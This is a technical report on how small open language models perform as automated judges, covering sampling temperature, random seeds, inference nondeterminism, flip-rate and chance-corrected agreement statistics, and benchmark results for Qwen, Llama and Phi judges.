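# When small language models acting as judges guess at random, and what changing the random seed reveals

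## What does a model do when it judges, and where does randomness enter?

A language model acts as a judge when someone asks it to grade or compare answers written by people or other models. This is called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM for large language model), and people use it because human graders are slow and expensive. In an early systematic test, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, choose between pairs of chatbot answers. They compared its choices with the votes of 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students. When both sides named a winner, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time.

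Many people would like to use far smaller models for the same job. "Small" here means an open model, one whose weights anybody can download, with at most about 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and most of the interest is in models with fewer than 4 billion. Some verdicts from small models are close to chance. Some change when the user changes only the random seed, the number that starts the software's supply of random numbers. These are separate problems, because the way a model produces a verdict allows either to occur without the other.

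One reason to use a small judge is to save money. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gives the cost of grading N answers as N × (αB_in + βB), where B_in is the length of the prompt in tokens (words or pieces of words), B is the number of tokens the judge may write, and α and β are the prices per input and output token. It describes this cost as a bottleneck beyond about ten thousand answers. A model run on your own graphics card has no price per token, and it can be quick. In *Our Own Jev* (2026), a judge with 4 billion parameters on a single A100 card took a median of 176 milliseconds per session, or about three minutes for 1,000 sessions. A frontier model took about half an hour and cost about $6.30, though the half hour includes overheads that the 176 milliseconds exclude.

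Privacy is the other common reason. *aipsy-judge* (2026) presents a local model that checks chatbot conversations for psychological safety, and stresses that the transcript never leaves the machine, so there is no transfer to secure. The model has 26 billion parameters, above this report's cut-off, but the same argument applies to smaller models.

### What people ask of a judge

Zheng and colleagues described three judging formats that most later work has kept. In pairwise judging, the judge gets a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In pointwise scoring, it gets one answer and gives it a score, commonly from 1 to 10. In reference-based judging, the prompt also contains a correct or exemplary answer for comparison. The formats can be combined. For example, Laddha and colleagues give the judge a reference answer and ask only for "correct" or "incorrect".

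Pairwise judging requires many more comparisons as the number of systems grows. Ten systems make 45 pairs per question, and a hundred make 4,950. Pointwise scoring avoids this growth in pairs, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss subtle differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to change more than preferences do if the judge model is replaced.

A few public tests supply much of the evidence on how well judges do:

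- MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn questions on subjects from roleplay to maths, with human votes on the answers.
- *RewardBench*, by Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), sets a better answer against a worse one in chat, safety and reasoning, so random picks score 50%.
- *RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), is a harder successor that mostly hides one good answer among four, which brings random picks down to 25%.
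- *JudgeBench*, by Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), has 350 pairs of one correct and one subtly wrong answer to hard questions, and shows every pair in both orders.

### One verdict, step by step

A freshly trained language model only continues text. Instruction tuning trains it further, on requests paired with good replies, so that it answers. Zheng and colleagues compared LLaMA-13B with Vicuna-13B, which is LLaMA-13B after training on conversations. They asked each model to explain, with three examples, how a bond purchase by the Federal Reserve affects daily life. LLaMA-13B repeated variations on "increasing the money supply", while Vicuna-13B gave three examples. The small judges discussed here have all had some form of instruction tuning.

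In a pairwise judgment, a program fills a template with an instruction, the user's question and two answers labelled A and B. *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2026) uses a template for direct verdicts that requires a single machine-readable line containing A, B, or C for a tie. From the prompt, the model computes a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A formula turns the logits into probabilities. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. The verdict letter comes a few characters into the reply. The verdict margin is the difference between the logits of the candidate letters at that position.

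Finally, the parser, which is ordinary code, searches the reply for the letter and records it. It may not find one. Laddha and colleagues tested 13 small models with a limit of ten tokens per reply. Every model with at least 1.5 billion parameters gave a readable verdict at least 99.9% of the time, while Llama-3.2-1B did so 94% of the time. They score unreadable verdicts as wrong, so Llama-3.2-1B lost six points regardless of how well it judged.

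### Temperature

The formula that turns logits into probabilities is the softmax. For a token *i* with logit *a*<sub>i</sub> it reads

$$p_T(i) = \frac{e^{a_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{a_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over all the candidates and *T* is the temperature, a setting the user chooses. With only two candidates, A and B, everything depends on the margin *m* between them:

$$p_T(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m/T}}$$

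Suppose A has a logit of 2.0 and B has 1.5, a margin of 0.5. At temperature 1, the software draws A 62% of the time, and two independent runs disagree 47% of the time, slightly less than the 50% expected from two fair coin flips. The table compares this judge with one whose margin is 4.

| Temperature | Chance of A, margin 0.5 | Two runs disagree | Chance of A, margin 4 | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
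| 1 | 62% | 47% | 98% | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 39% | 99.97% | 0.07% |
| 0.05 | 99.995% | 0.01% | practically 100% | practically 0% |

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest logit. This is greedy decoding, and the seed has no effect on it.

In the bottom row, the two judges are indistinguishable, even though one of them barely favored one answer over the other. Lowering the temperature hides how narrow the lead was, but it never changes which letter is ahead and adds no information about the answers. Li and colleagues say more generally that temperature mostly affects how much verdicts vary and has much less effect on how often they are right. Their data support this at ordinary settings. Google's Gemma 3 27B, giving direct pairwise verdicts on MT-Bench questions, agreed with the human votes 59% of the time at both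 temperature 0.01 and temperature 1.

### What the seed fixes

To make a draw, the software produces a number between 0 and 1. In the example at temperature 1, a number below 0.62 gives A and anything higher gives B. The number looks random, but it comes from a fixed procedure that produces the same sequence every time it starts from the same seed.

The same seed gives the same verdict as long as the prompt, model, settings and arithmetic are also the same. Fixing the seed doesn't change the logits, so the probability of A stays at 62%. If seed 42 yields a draw of 0.71, which is above 0.62, the verdict is B every time, even though about 62 in every 100 seeds would give A. Repeating the run with that seed therefore can't show whether the verdict is typical. To find out, the user has to read the probabilities directly or run many seeds. Even changing a comma in the prompt shifts the logits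 a little, so the same draw of 0.71 may then give a different verdict.

*aipsy-judge* presents repeatability at a fixed seed as a guarantee of honesty, because anyone can rerun the model and get the published score. This protects against a misreported number, but it doesn't show what the score would be under a different seed, such as 43.

Training also uses random numbers, typically to set the initial weights and the order of the examples, and these come from a separate seed. Changing the training seed produces a different model, with different logits for every prompt, while changing the sampling seed produces another draw from the same model. From here on, "seed" means the sampling seed, which Li and colleagues varied when they ran each of their judging conditions ten times.

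### Why written reasoning adds chances to diverge

Many prompts call for an explanation before the verdict. A verdict given without one depends on very few random draws, but a 200-token explanation adds 200 more, and each one changes the text from which the model computes all later logits. If two runs had a 99% chance of picking the same token at every step, they would produce the same 200 tokens only about 13% of the time.

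Most of those differences affect only the wording. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow and colleagues (2024) looked for the ones that affect more than that. At each token of a finished text, they substituted alternatives the model might have drawn and let it continue from there. In GPT-3.5 they found single tokens after which the model went abruptly from low to high confidence in a final answer. A follow-up, *Forking Fast* (2026), describes long stretches where the likely outcome stays the same, interrupted by sudden shifts.

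A judge can therefore look confident in a verdict that was settled by chance. Suppose one run writes "Answer A is more detailed" and another writes "Answer A contains an error". Each run then picks its final letter with a probability of perhaps 99%, but the two letters are opposite. Anyone who inspects only the verdict margin sees two confident judgments and misses the random choice made a hundred tokens earlier.

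Li and colleagues' data on judges are consistent with the findings of Bigelow and colleagues, who did not study judges. At temperature 1, consecutive runs of Gemma 3 27B gave the same pairwise verdict on MT-Bench 99% of the time when it answered directly and 96% of the time when it reasoned first. The drop is modest, and Gemma 3 27B is well above the small range. This report later covers how often small judges change their verdicts.

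Laddha and colleagues report that models that always write out a long chain of reasoning, such as Phi-4-Reasoning, cannot produce valid output under greedy decoding. They ran these models at temperature 0.6 instead, which means the seed can always affect the verdict.

### Why temperature 0 is not quite the end of it

Computers round as they add, so the same numbers added in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process many requests together in a batch, and the batch size changes the order of the additions. The logits for one prompt therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is.

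These tiny differences can grow. Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent a large Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". When the researchers switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes the same effect in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought and a different answer.

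Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared the top token chosen by Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps. At all 62, the two leading logits were within 0.05 of each other, which was true of only 4.3% of steps overall. This threshold depends on the number format. The disturbance was eight times larger in bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format, than in the float16 used for that test, and 32-bit arithmetic produced no changes. The study measured ordinary text rather than verdicts, but the arithmetic is the same. This kind of noise can change a direct verdict with a margin of 0.01 but not one with a margin of 4.

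Judges on commercial servers sometimes change their verdicts between runs, even at temperature 0. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) reran a fixed version of GPT-4.1 on the same 500 prompts, and the outcome changed on 21.2% of them. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that some changes remain at temperature 0 in two smaller OpenAI models and suggests rounding and batching as the likely cause. Rerunning a hosted model cannot confirm that explanation, but researchers can check it by running a judge on their own machine, first on one item at a time and then in batches.

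## How would a judge that guesses show up in the data?

A single verdict can't show whether a judge is guessing, because a random choice between two answers is right half the time. A tester has to collect many verdicts and compare them with the correct choices, with the results of second runs on the same prompts, and with the results of runs that show the two answers in the opposite order.

In pairwise judging without ties, suppose someone has labelled the better answer in each pair. Let *p* be the probability that the judge picks that answer on a given item. If the judge guesses at random, *p* is 0.5.

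### Accuracy, disagreement and swaps

Accuracy is the mean of *p* over all the items.

Run-to-run disagreement is the probability that two runs on the same prompt, differing only in the seed, give different verdicts. One run has to be right and the other wrong. This can happen in two ways, each with probability *p*(1 − *p*), so each item contributes

$$2p(1-p)$$

and the judge's figure is the mean of these contributions. An item contributes nothing when *p* is 0 or 1, and at most 0.5, when *p* is 0.5. The averaging has to come last. Imagine a judge that is always right on 70% of the items and always wrong on the other 30%. Its mean *p* is 0.7, and putting 0.7 into the formula gives 0.42, but this judge never changes a verdict and its true disagreement is zero.

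The swap flip rate is the share of pairs for which the judge prefers a different answer once the two trade places. To calculate it, let *a* be the probability of picking the better answer when it comes first, and *b* the probability when it comes second. With order balanced, accuracy is the mean of (*a* + *b*)/2. The preference changes if the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other:

$$a(1-b) + b(1-a) = \big[a(1-a) + b(1-b)\big] + (a-b)^2$$

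The square bracket on the right is the run-to-run disagreement, averaged over the two orders. So the swap flip rate is this disagreement, which would be there even without a swap, plus a term for the effect of position. If order makes no difference, the swap flip rate equals the run-to-run disagreement.

### Five artificial judges

The table applies these definitions to five invented judges, with the better answer in each slot half the time.

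| Judge | Accuracy | Run-to-run disagreement | Swap flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Coin that picks the first slot 80% of the time | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Always picks the first slot | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Fixed irrelevant taste, right half the time | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Informed but noisy, *p* = 0.7 on every item | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The judge with the irrelevant preference might always choose the answer with more commas, on a test where commas have nothing to do with quality. It would pick the same answer on every run, whichever order the answers appeared in, so only comparing its verdicts with the labels would show that they are worthless.

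Four of these judges score 50%, but only one tosses a fair coin, so accuracy near 50% doesn't prove guessing. It shows that the verdicts carry no information about quality on this test. The remedy depends on what produced the verdicts. For example, running the always-first judge a hundred times and taking a vote changes nothing.

Changes from seed to seed don't prove guessing either. The informed judge changes its verdict in 42% of reruns, more often than the 80% coin does, even though it is the only one of the five whose verdicts carry any information about the answers. The same 42% rate also fits a judge with *p* = 0.7 on half the items and *p* = 0.3 on the rest, which has an accuracy of 50%.

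Disagreement does put a ceiling on accuracy, though. If *D* is the run-to-run disagreement, then

$$\text{accuracy} \le 0.5 + \sqrt{\frac{0.5 - D}{2}}$$

The ceiling is 70% when *D* is 0.42, 60% when it is 0.48, and 50%, the same as a coin flip, when it is 0.50. Very high disagreement is therefore strong evidence of guessing, but moderate disagreement is compatible with almost any explanation.

Low disagreement is even weaker evidence, because greedy decoding hides near-ties by always picking the leading letter, however small its lead. If that letter is always A, a judge with no real preference behaves like one that always picks the first answer. If it depends on incidental wording, the judge behaves like one with a consistent preference for something irrelevant. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) make the same point in *Reliability without Validity* about test-retest reliability, which measures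 how often a judge agrees with itself over repeated runs. A judge that always favors position A gets a perfect score. They also found that Qwen 3 8B came close to this, repeating itself almost perfectly at temperature 0 while strongly favoring one position.

### Reading the swap flip rate

Noise alone can't push the swap flip rate above 50%, because that is the most that repeated runs of a noisy judge can disagree. Any excess has to come from position. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used this argument in *Who Judges Matters*, where a panel of open models reversed 55.4% of pairs overall. The Gemma 2 judge reversed 78.8%, about the rate expected from choosing at random with an 88% chance of picking one particular slot.

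When swapping the answers changes fewer than half of a judge's verdicts, the cause is ambiguous until somebody also reruns the judge with the answers in the same order. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) ran both tests in *Will the Judge Flip?* on four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using greedy decoding. On 100 pairs, repeating the original order changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47, depending on the model. All of those changes were therefore effects of order.

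Reversals also limit a judge's accuracy. When a judge reverses its verdict on a pair, it is right in exactly one of the two orders, so its accuracy on reversed pairs must be 50%, as Shaik and colleagues point out. A judge that reverses 40% of its pairs can't score above 80% over both orders, even if it gets every other pair right.

Some researchers measure position bias more simply, as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that go to the first slot. Norman and colleagues report both this measure and the swap flip rate. The 80% coin scores 0.30 on this measure, and the always-first judge scores 0.50. But a judge that always picks the first slot for short answers and the second for long ones could score zero, because the opposite leanings cancel, and still reverse its verdict on every pair when the answers are swapped.

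Papers also define a flip differently. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) counts a pair as flipped if the output in either order is invalid, so a model that often breaks the required format gets a higher flip rate even if its preference doesn't change.

### Flip rate, entropy and the number of runs

The flip rate describes a single item over many runs. It is the share of runs that depart from the item's most common verdict:

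$$1 - \frac{\text{runs giving the most common verdict}}{\text{all runs}}$$

*The Coin Flip Judge?* and Ayyagari's *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) define "flip rate" differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a judge that picks A in nine runs and B in one has a flip rate of 10%. Ayyagari uses the term for the share of pairs of runs that differ, which this report calls run-to-run disagreement. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and nine of those match the lone B with an A, so the same item has a flip rate of 20%. Ayyagari also counts any move to or from a tie as a flip.

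Entropy measures how widely an item's verdicts spread:

$$H = -\sum_v q_v \log_2 q_v$$

where *q*<sub>v</sub> is the share of runs that give verdict *v*. It is 0 bits if every run agrees, 0.88 bits for a 70–30 split and 1 bit for an even split between two verdicts. With three verdicts the maximum is 1.58 bits. Entropy has to be computed item by item. If someone pools the verdicts from all the items, the comma-counting judge shows a healthy mix of A and B and close to 1 bit, although it never changes its mind about any pair.

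The flip rate has a trap when the number of runs is small. Suppose a fair coin judges one item five times. Two times in 32, all five runs agree and the flip rate is 0. Ten times in 32 the split is four to one, for a flip rate of 20%. The other 20 times it is three to two, for 40%. The average is

$$\frac{2}{32}\times 0 + \frac{10}{32}\times 20\% + \frac{20}{32}\times 40\% = 31.25\%$$

If a judge guesses between two verdicts at random, its most common verdict over repeated runs is the one that happened to come up more often, so the judge will usually look slightly more consistent than it is.

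| Runs per item | Expected flip rate of a fair coin | Chance that all runs agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 31% | 6% |
| 10 | 38% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 44% | practically 0% |

The expected flip rate for a judge that guesses rises towards 50% as the number of runs grows, but never reaches it. With five runs, it is about 31%, so an average flip rate of 31% is not evidence that the judge is doing better than guessing. With three runs, the judge gives the same verdict every time on an average of a quarter of the items it decides at random, so those items look stable.

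*The Coin Flip Judge?* compares its average flip rate of 13.6%, over 50 runs, with a random baseline of 50%. For two verdicts the right baseline is 44%, but the conclusion still holds because 13.6% is far below either figure. A problem that is harder to correct for is that the order of the answers varied at random between runs, so the flips mix position effects with sampling noise. If verdicts in such an experiment are recorded by answer rather than by slot, a judge that always picks the first answer would have the same flip rate as a fair coin, even though its choices involve no randomness.

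Counting pairs of runs avoids the small-sample problem, because the expected share of pairs that differ is 2*p*(1 − *p*) however many runs there are. More runs only make the estimate more precise. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) averages over pairs this way. Going from three reruns per item to six, which raises the number of pairs from 3 to 15, changed its estimate by at most 0.4 percentage points.

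The share of items whose verdict ever changes grows with the number of runs, as Ayyagari warns. If a judge gives the same verdict on an item 95% of the time, that item has a 23% chance of showing at least one change in five runs and a 92% chance in fifty. These shares can therefore be compared only between studies with the same number of runs.

### When chance is not 50%

Everything so far assumed that the better answer is in each slot half the time. When a judge instead labels single answers "correct" or "incorrect", there is no such balance between the two labels. If 90% of the answers are correct, a judge that always says "correct" scores 90%.

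Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *P*<sub>o</sub>, with the agreement *P*<sub>e</sub> that two raters would reach if each gave out labels at random at their usual rates:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

For the judge that always says "correct", *P*<sub>e</sub> is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. That equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and negative when agreement is below chance.

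An alternative is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects. A judge that ignores the content scores 50%, whatever the mix of answers. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing judges. They also express it as Youden's J, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so guessing scores 0.

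| Judge, when 90% of answers are correct | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "correct" | 90% | 50% | 0 |
| Says "correct" at random, 90% of the time | 82% | 50% | 0 |
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Accepts 90% of correct answers, rejects 60% of wrong ones | 87% | 75% | 0.41 |

The only useful judge in this table has a lower accuracy than the one that never reads the answer. This also happens with real graders. Collot and colleagues compare two graders on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% violate a policy. The first has an accuracy of 85% and the second 90%, but the first catches 76% of the violations while the second catches 57%, and the first has a higher balanced accuracy. A program that always printed "no violation" would have had an accuracy of 91.7%, higher than both.

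Pairwise tests can have the same problem. Norman and colleagues note that the standard loader for RewardBench puts every better answer in slot A. A judge's accuracy then equals the share of verdicts in which it picks A. Chance agreement equals that same share, so kappa is zero for every judge. The researchers shuffled the order of the answers to get a usable result.

### What kappa can't settle

Kappa depends on the mix of labels, even when the judge stays the same. The useful judge in the table has a kappa of 0.41 when 10% of the answers are wrong, 0.50 when half are wrong, and 0.09 when only 1% are wrong. Its balanced accuracy is 75% in all three cases. A kappa near zero can therefore mean that the judge is uninformative, or that one label is so common that a few mistakes lower kappa sharply.

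The second explanation often applies in safety work, where violations are rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash had high raw agreement with human annotators on two rare kinds of violation by coding agents, but kappas of −0.01 and −0.02. Its kappa on another kind was 0.85. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked judges whether a reply was a refusal, once in English and again in five translations. Two of the judges each agreed with themselves 99.89% of the time but had a Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected score related to kappa) of 0.00, because almost no reply was a refusal. A third judge used only one label, so it agreed with itself 100% of the time and its alpha is undefined (the formula divides zero by zero).

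Some researchers replace kappa with other statistics. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) checks its human annotators on deliberately lopsided sets and reports raw agreement along with PABAK and Gwet's AC1, two statistics that don't drop sharply when one label dominates. That is defensible for human annotators who are plainly reading the material, but it would be a poor way to catch a guessing judge. With two labels, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus 1, so a judge that always says "correct" scores 0.80 on the 90% test. Its AC1 score is 0.89.

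Collot and colleagues object to kappa because, when the truth is known, a judge should be measured by its accuracy, and a correction for chance agreement between raters is irrelevant. Their argument is persuasive for maths answers that a program has checked, but less so for human preferences, where each label is itself one rater's opinion. In either case, a four-cell table that counts each verdict against each true label shows whether a low kappa comes from the judge or from the mix of labels.

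### Ties and more than two choices

If the judge can also declare a tie, a guesser that picks evenly among the three options matches the label a third of the time. A judge that always gives the most common label may do better. On the human labels that Awuni and colleagues collected, that strategy would score 42.1%, and their panel of judges scored 57.1%.

Norman and colleagues warn that 85% agreement on MT-Bench amounts to a kappa of only about 0.48, and they attribute this to chance agreement of one third. But with *P*<sub>e</sub> at one third, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. Most of the gap between 0.78 and 0.48 probably comes from ties, because their 85% leaves out the comparisons that humans called even, while their kappa seems to include them. On RewardBench, where every pair has a winner, their figures fit the formula. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 95.6% agreement should give a kappa of 0.91,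 and they report 0.90.

Ties change the repeatability measures as well. With more than two verdicts, run-to-run disagreement on an item becomes

$$1 - \sum_v q_v^2$$

A judge that guesses evenly among three verdicts disagrees with itself 67% of the time, and its flip rate also approaches 67%. This is how one item in *The Coin Flip Judge?* could reach a flip rate of 56%, which would be impossible with only two verdicts. *mimeo* (2026) points out that swap consistency can't be compared with 50% when ties are possible, because the chance rate depends on how often the judge calls a tie. The even guesser gives the same verdict in both orders 33% of the time, while a judge that says "tie" 90% of the time and otherwise picks a winner at random does so 81.5% of the time.

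The scoring rule matters even without ties. JudgeBench counts contradictory verdicts from the two orders as wrong, so a judge has to be right in both. A fair coin then scores 25%, although the paper compares its results with a random baseline of 50%. The 80% coin scores 16%, and the always-first judge scores 0%. The judge with the irrelevant taste, which counts commas, still scores 50%. That is slightly more than the informed judge, which is right 70% of the time in each order but drops to 49% under this rule.

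With five options, a judge that guesses evenly is right 20% of the time, and its answers differ between two runs 80% of the time. Disagreement of 50% between runs would suggest random guessing if there were two options, but with five it suggests fairly settled preferences. Grades from 1 to 5 need particular care if the tester also accepts grades one point away from the true grade. When the true grades are spread evenly, a judge that picks grades at random is within one point 52% of the time, and a judge that always gives a 3 is within one point 60% of the time.

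## How close to chance do small judges come, and on which tasks?

The smallest judges score near chance on some tests but can do much better on others. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, on RewardBench. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, so chance is 50%. The table shows accuracy at temperature 0.7 with thinking mode (written reasoning before the verdict) off.

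| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.0% | 44.5% | 47.8% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.5% | 46.6% | 71.6% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% |

Accuracy depends as much on the category as on the model's size. The 1.7B model picks the better answer in 86% of ordinary chat comparisons but falls below 50% on Chat Hard, where the differences between answers are subtler. Only the 4B model is clearly above chance in every category, and on Chat Hard it averaged just 56% across samples from 23 language versions of the test.

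### Is 44.5% a guess?

Jayarao and colleagues describe the 0.6B model as worse than random on Chat Hard and Safety, but part of the shortfall is a formatting problem. The model judged each of 456 pairs twice, and 406 of the 912 judgments were correct (44.5%). In 33 cases it gave no readable verdict, which counts as wrong. Of the 879 readable verdicts, 46.2% were correct.

To see whether a coin could do this badly, compare the shortfall with the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation. For 912 tosses it is

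$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{912}} \approx 1.66 \text{ percentage points}$$

The published score is 3.3 standard errors below 50%, a gap that a fair coin would almost never produce. Excluding the unreadable verdicts reduces the gap to 2.3 standard errors, and a fair coin would produce a gap at least that large in about one test in forty.

Even that distance from chance may be overstated, because the calculation treats the two orders of a pair as independent choices. A judge with a consistent but irrelevant preference picks the same answer in both orders, so the test contains only about half as many independent choices. The result is then 1.6 standard errors from chance, which could easily be luck.

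The researchers tried eight set-ups on this model, including worked examples and thinking mode, and all eight scored below 50% on Chat Hard, which is some further evidence of a pull toward the worse answer. One of them, which added a reference answer, scored only 45.8% even though every verdict was readable. But all eight used the same pairs, so the results can't rule out an irrelevant preference that happened to lower scores on this test. The most likely explanation is a weak pull toward the worse answer combined with a lot of guessing. Jayarao and colleagues suggest that judges without thinking mode fall back on surface cues here, which would produce such a pull if the worse answer often looks better.

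With the same correction for unreadable verdicts, the 0.6B model's score rises to 49.1% on Safety, which is indistinguishable from chance, and to about 56% on Reasoning. The uncorrected Reasoning score looked like pure chance, but the model's verdicts contained some information.

The 4B model's mistakes on Chat Hard are more consistent. In a separate test on a sample of RewardBench, it kept its preference on 73% of the Chat Hard pairs when the order of the two responses was swapped. Given its 60% accuracy, that implies it was right in both orders on about 46% of pairs, wrong in both on about 26%, and changed its preference on the rest. If each judgment had independently had a 60% chance of being right, the model would have been wrong in both orders on only 16%.

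### Grading against a reference answer

Small judges do far better when they can see the correct answer. Laddha and colleagues tested 16 judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on eight public datasets of maths, science and general reasoning questions. Two student models each answered 32,412 questions, so each judge gave 64,824 verdicts per setting. The judge saw the question, the reference answer and the student's solution. A program supplied the labels by comparing the final answers. In the quick setting, the judge had ten tokens for its verdict and used greedy decoding.

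The students were usually right, so the baseline here is a judge that always answers "correct". That judge scores 68.4% when the students' accuracy on each dataset is weighted by the dataset's size, as in the paper's averages. The table compares some of the quick verdicts with that figure. GSM-Plus contains maths word problems, ARC-Easy contains school science questions, and HellaSwag contains passages for which the student must choose the most likely continuation.

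| Judge, ten-token verdict | All eight datasets | GSM-Plus | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "correct" | 68.4% | 69.7% | 85.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 39.6% | 48.0% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 67.9% | 72.1% | 85.1% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.1% | 88.5% | 87.3% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.6% | 97.7% | 83.1% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.5% | 97.2% | 60.8% | 55.4% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.6% | 97.0% | 88.0% | 79.5% |

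Qwen3-0.6B scores 67.9%, but on four of the eight datasets its score is within a quarter of a point of the always-"correct" judge's (top row). This strongly suggests that it accepts nearly everything, at least on those datasets.

Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, has the opposite habit. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 89% of the students' answers were right, yet this judge scored 31.5%, so it must have failed to accept at least 64% of the right answers. Its overall score of 43.2% is lower than a coin flip's, but a guesser could get the same score without reading the answers if it said "correct" 39% of the time and broke the format as often as this judge did. When allowed to reason, Llama-3.2-1B reached 65.5%, still lower than the judge that always says "correct".

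Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion or more parameters are clearly doing some grading. Qwen3-1.7B makes half as many errors as a judge that always answers "correct", and Microsoft's Phi-4 makes about a third as many as that judge. Laddha and colleagues report that in 60–65% of their errors, the top three judges accept a wrong answer. That implies Phi-4 accepts roughly a fifth of wrong answers and rejects roughly 6% of right ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 87%.

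Size alone doesn't explain the results, though. Qwen2.5-7B is excellent on maths but does worse on all five of the other datasets than a judge that always answers "correct". On ARC-Easy, it must have rejected at least 28% of the right answers, even though the reference was in the prompt. Laddha and colleagues suspect that it was trained heavily on maths. It also needed more than the ten tokens it was allowed, and its overall accuracy rose to 86.6% with a longer limit.

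The best judges may be better than their scores suggest. On HellaSwag, Phi-4, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B all score between 79.3% and 79.6%, and none of the 16 judges passes 80% even with long reasoning. This is more likely because the labelling program misread some of the students' answers than because the questions demand common sense, which is the explanation Laddha and colleagues give. The judge is given the correct letter and only has to compare it with the student's, and models from different companies stop at almost the same score.

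### The same kind of maths without the answer

Checking a solution without being given the correct answer is a different task. In *JudgeBoard*, Bi, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) showed judges a question and a student model's answer, and asked them to explain whether the answer was correct. They chose roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers. For three topics from the MATH dataset of competition problems, the published rates imply that 257 of the 500 answers were right, so a judge that always said "correct" would score 51.4%.

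Laddha and colleagues also used MATH, so the two studies can be compared. The next table pools results across the three topics for the judges that were not given a reference.

| Judge | Accuracy with reference | Accuracy without | Wrong answers caught without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "correct" | 63.4% | 51.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.5% | 54.0% | 6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.7% | 58.0% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.5% | 52.8% | 5% |
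| Qwen3-4B | 93.8% | 70.4% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.1% | 54.2% | 9% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 92.1% | 69.4% | 39% |

Llama-3.1-8B shows the contrast best. With the reference, it avoids three quarters of the errors made by a judge that always answers "correct". Without the reference, it avoids about 6%. The studies also differ in the student models, the choice of problems and the length of the judge's reply, among other things, so the reference may not explain the whole gap, but nothing else seems likely to explain most of it.

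These judges aren't guessing at random, though their scores in the middle column look like it. Qwen3-0.6B accepted 256 of the 257 right answers but rejected only 14 of the 243 wrong ones, where random guessing would have rejected about half. Bi and colleagues also found, across their datasets, that weak judges tend to agree with the student whether or not the student is right. Their verdicts are therefore predictable and would probably change little from seed to seed.

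Larger models aren't always better at catching wrong answers. Qwen3-8B caught fewer than Qwen3-4B, and Mixtral 8x22B, which is far larger than the small models, caught only 11%. The best judge in the study, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, caught 72%.

### Scoring open-ended work

Many users want a judge for work that has no single correct answer. Laddha and colleagues tested their 16 judges on two such tasks, giving them plenty of room to reason and asking for scores from 1 to 5. On SummEval, the judges rated 1,600 summaries of news articles for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and the researchers compared the judges' scores with those of human experts. On MT-Bench, the judges rated whole conversations, and the researchers compared these scores with those of two much larger models.

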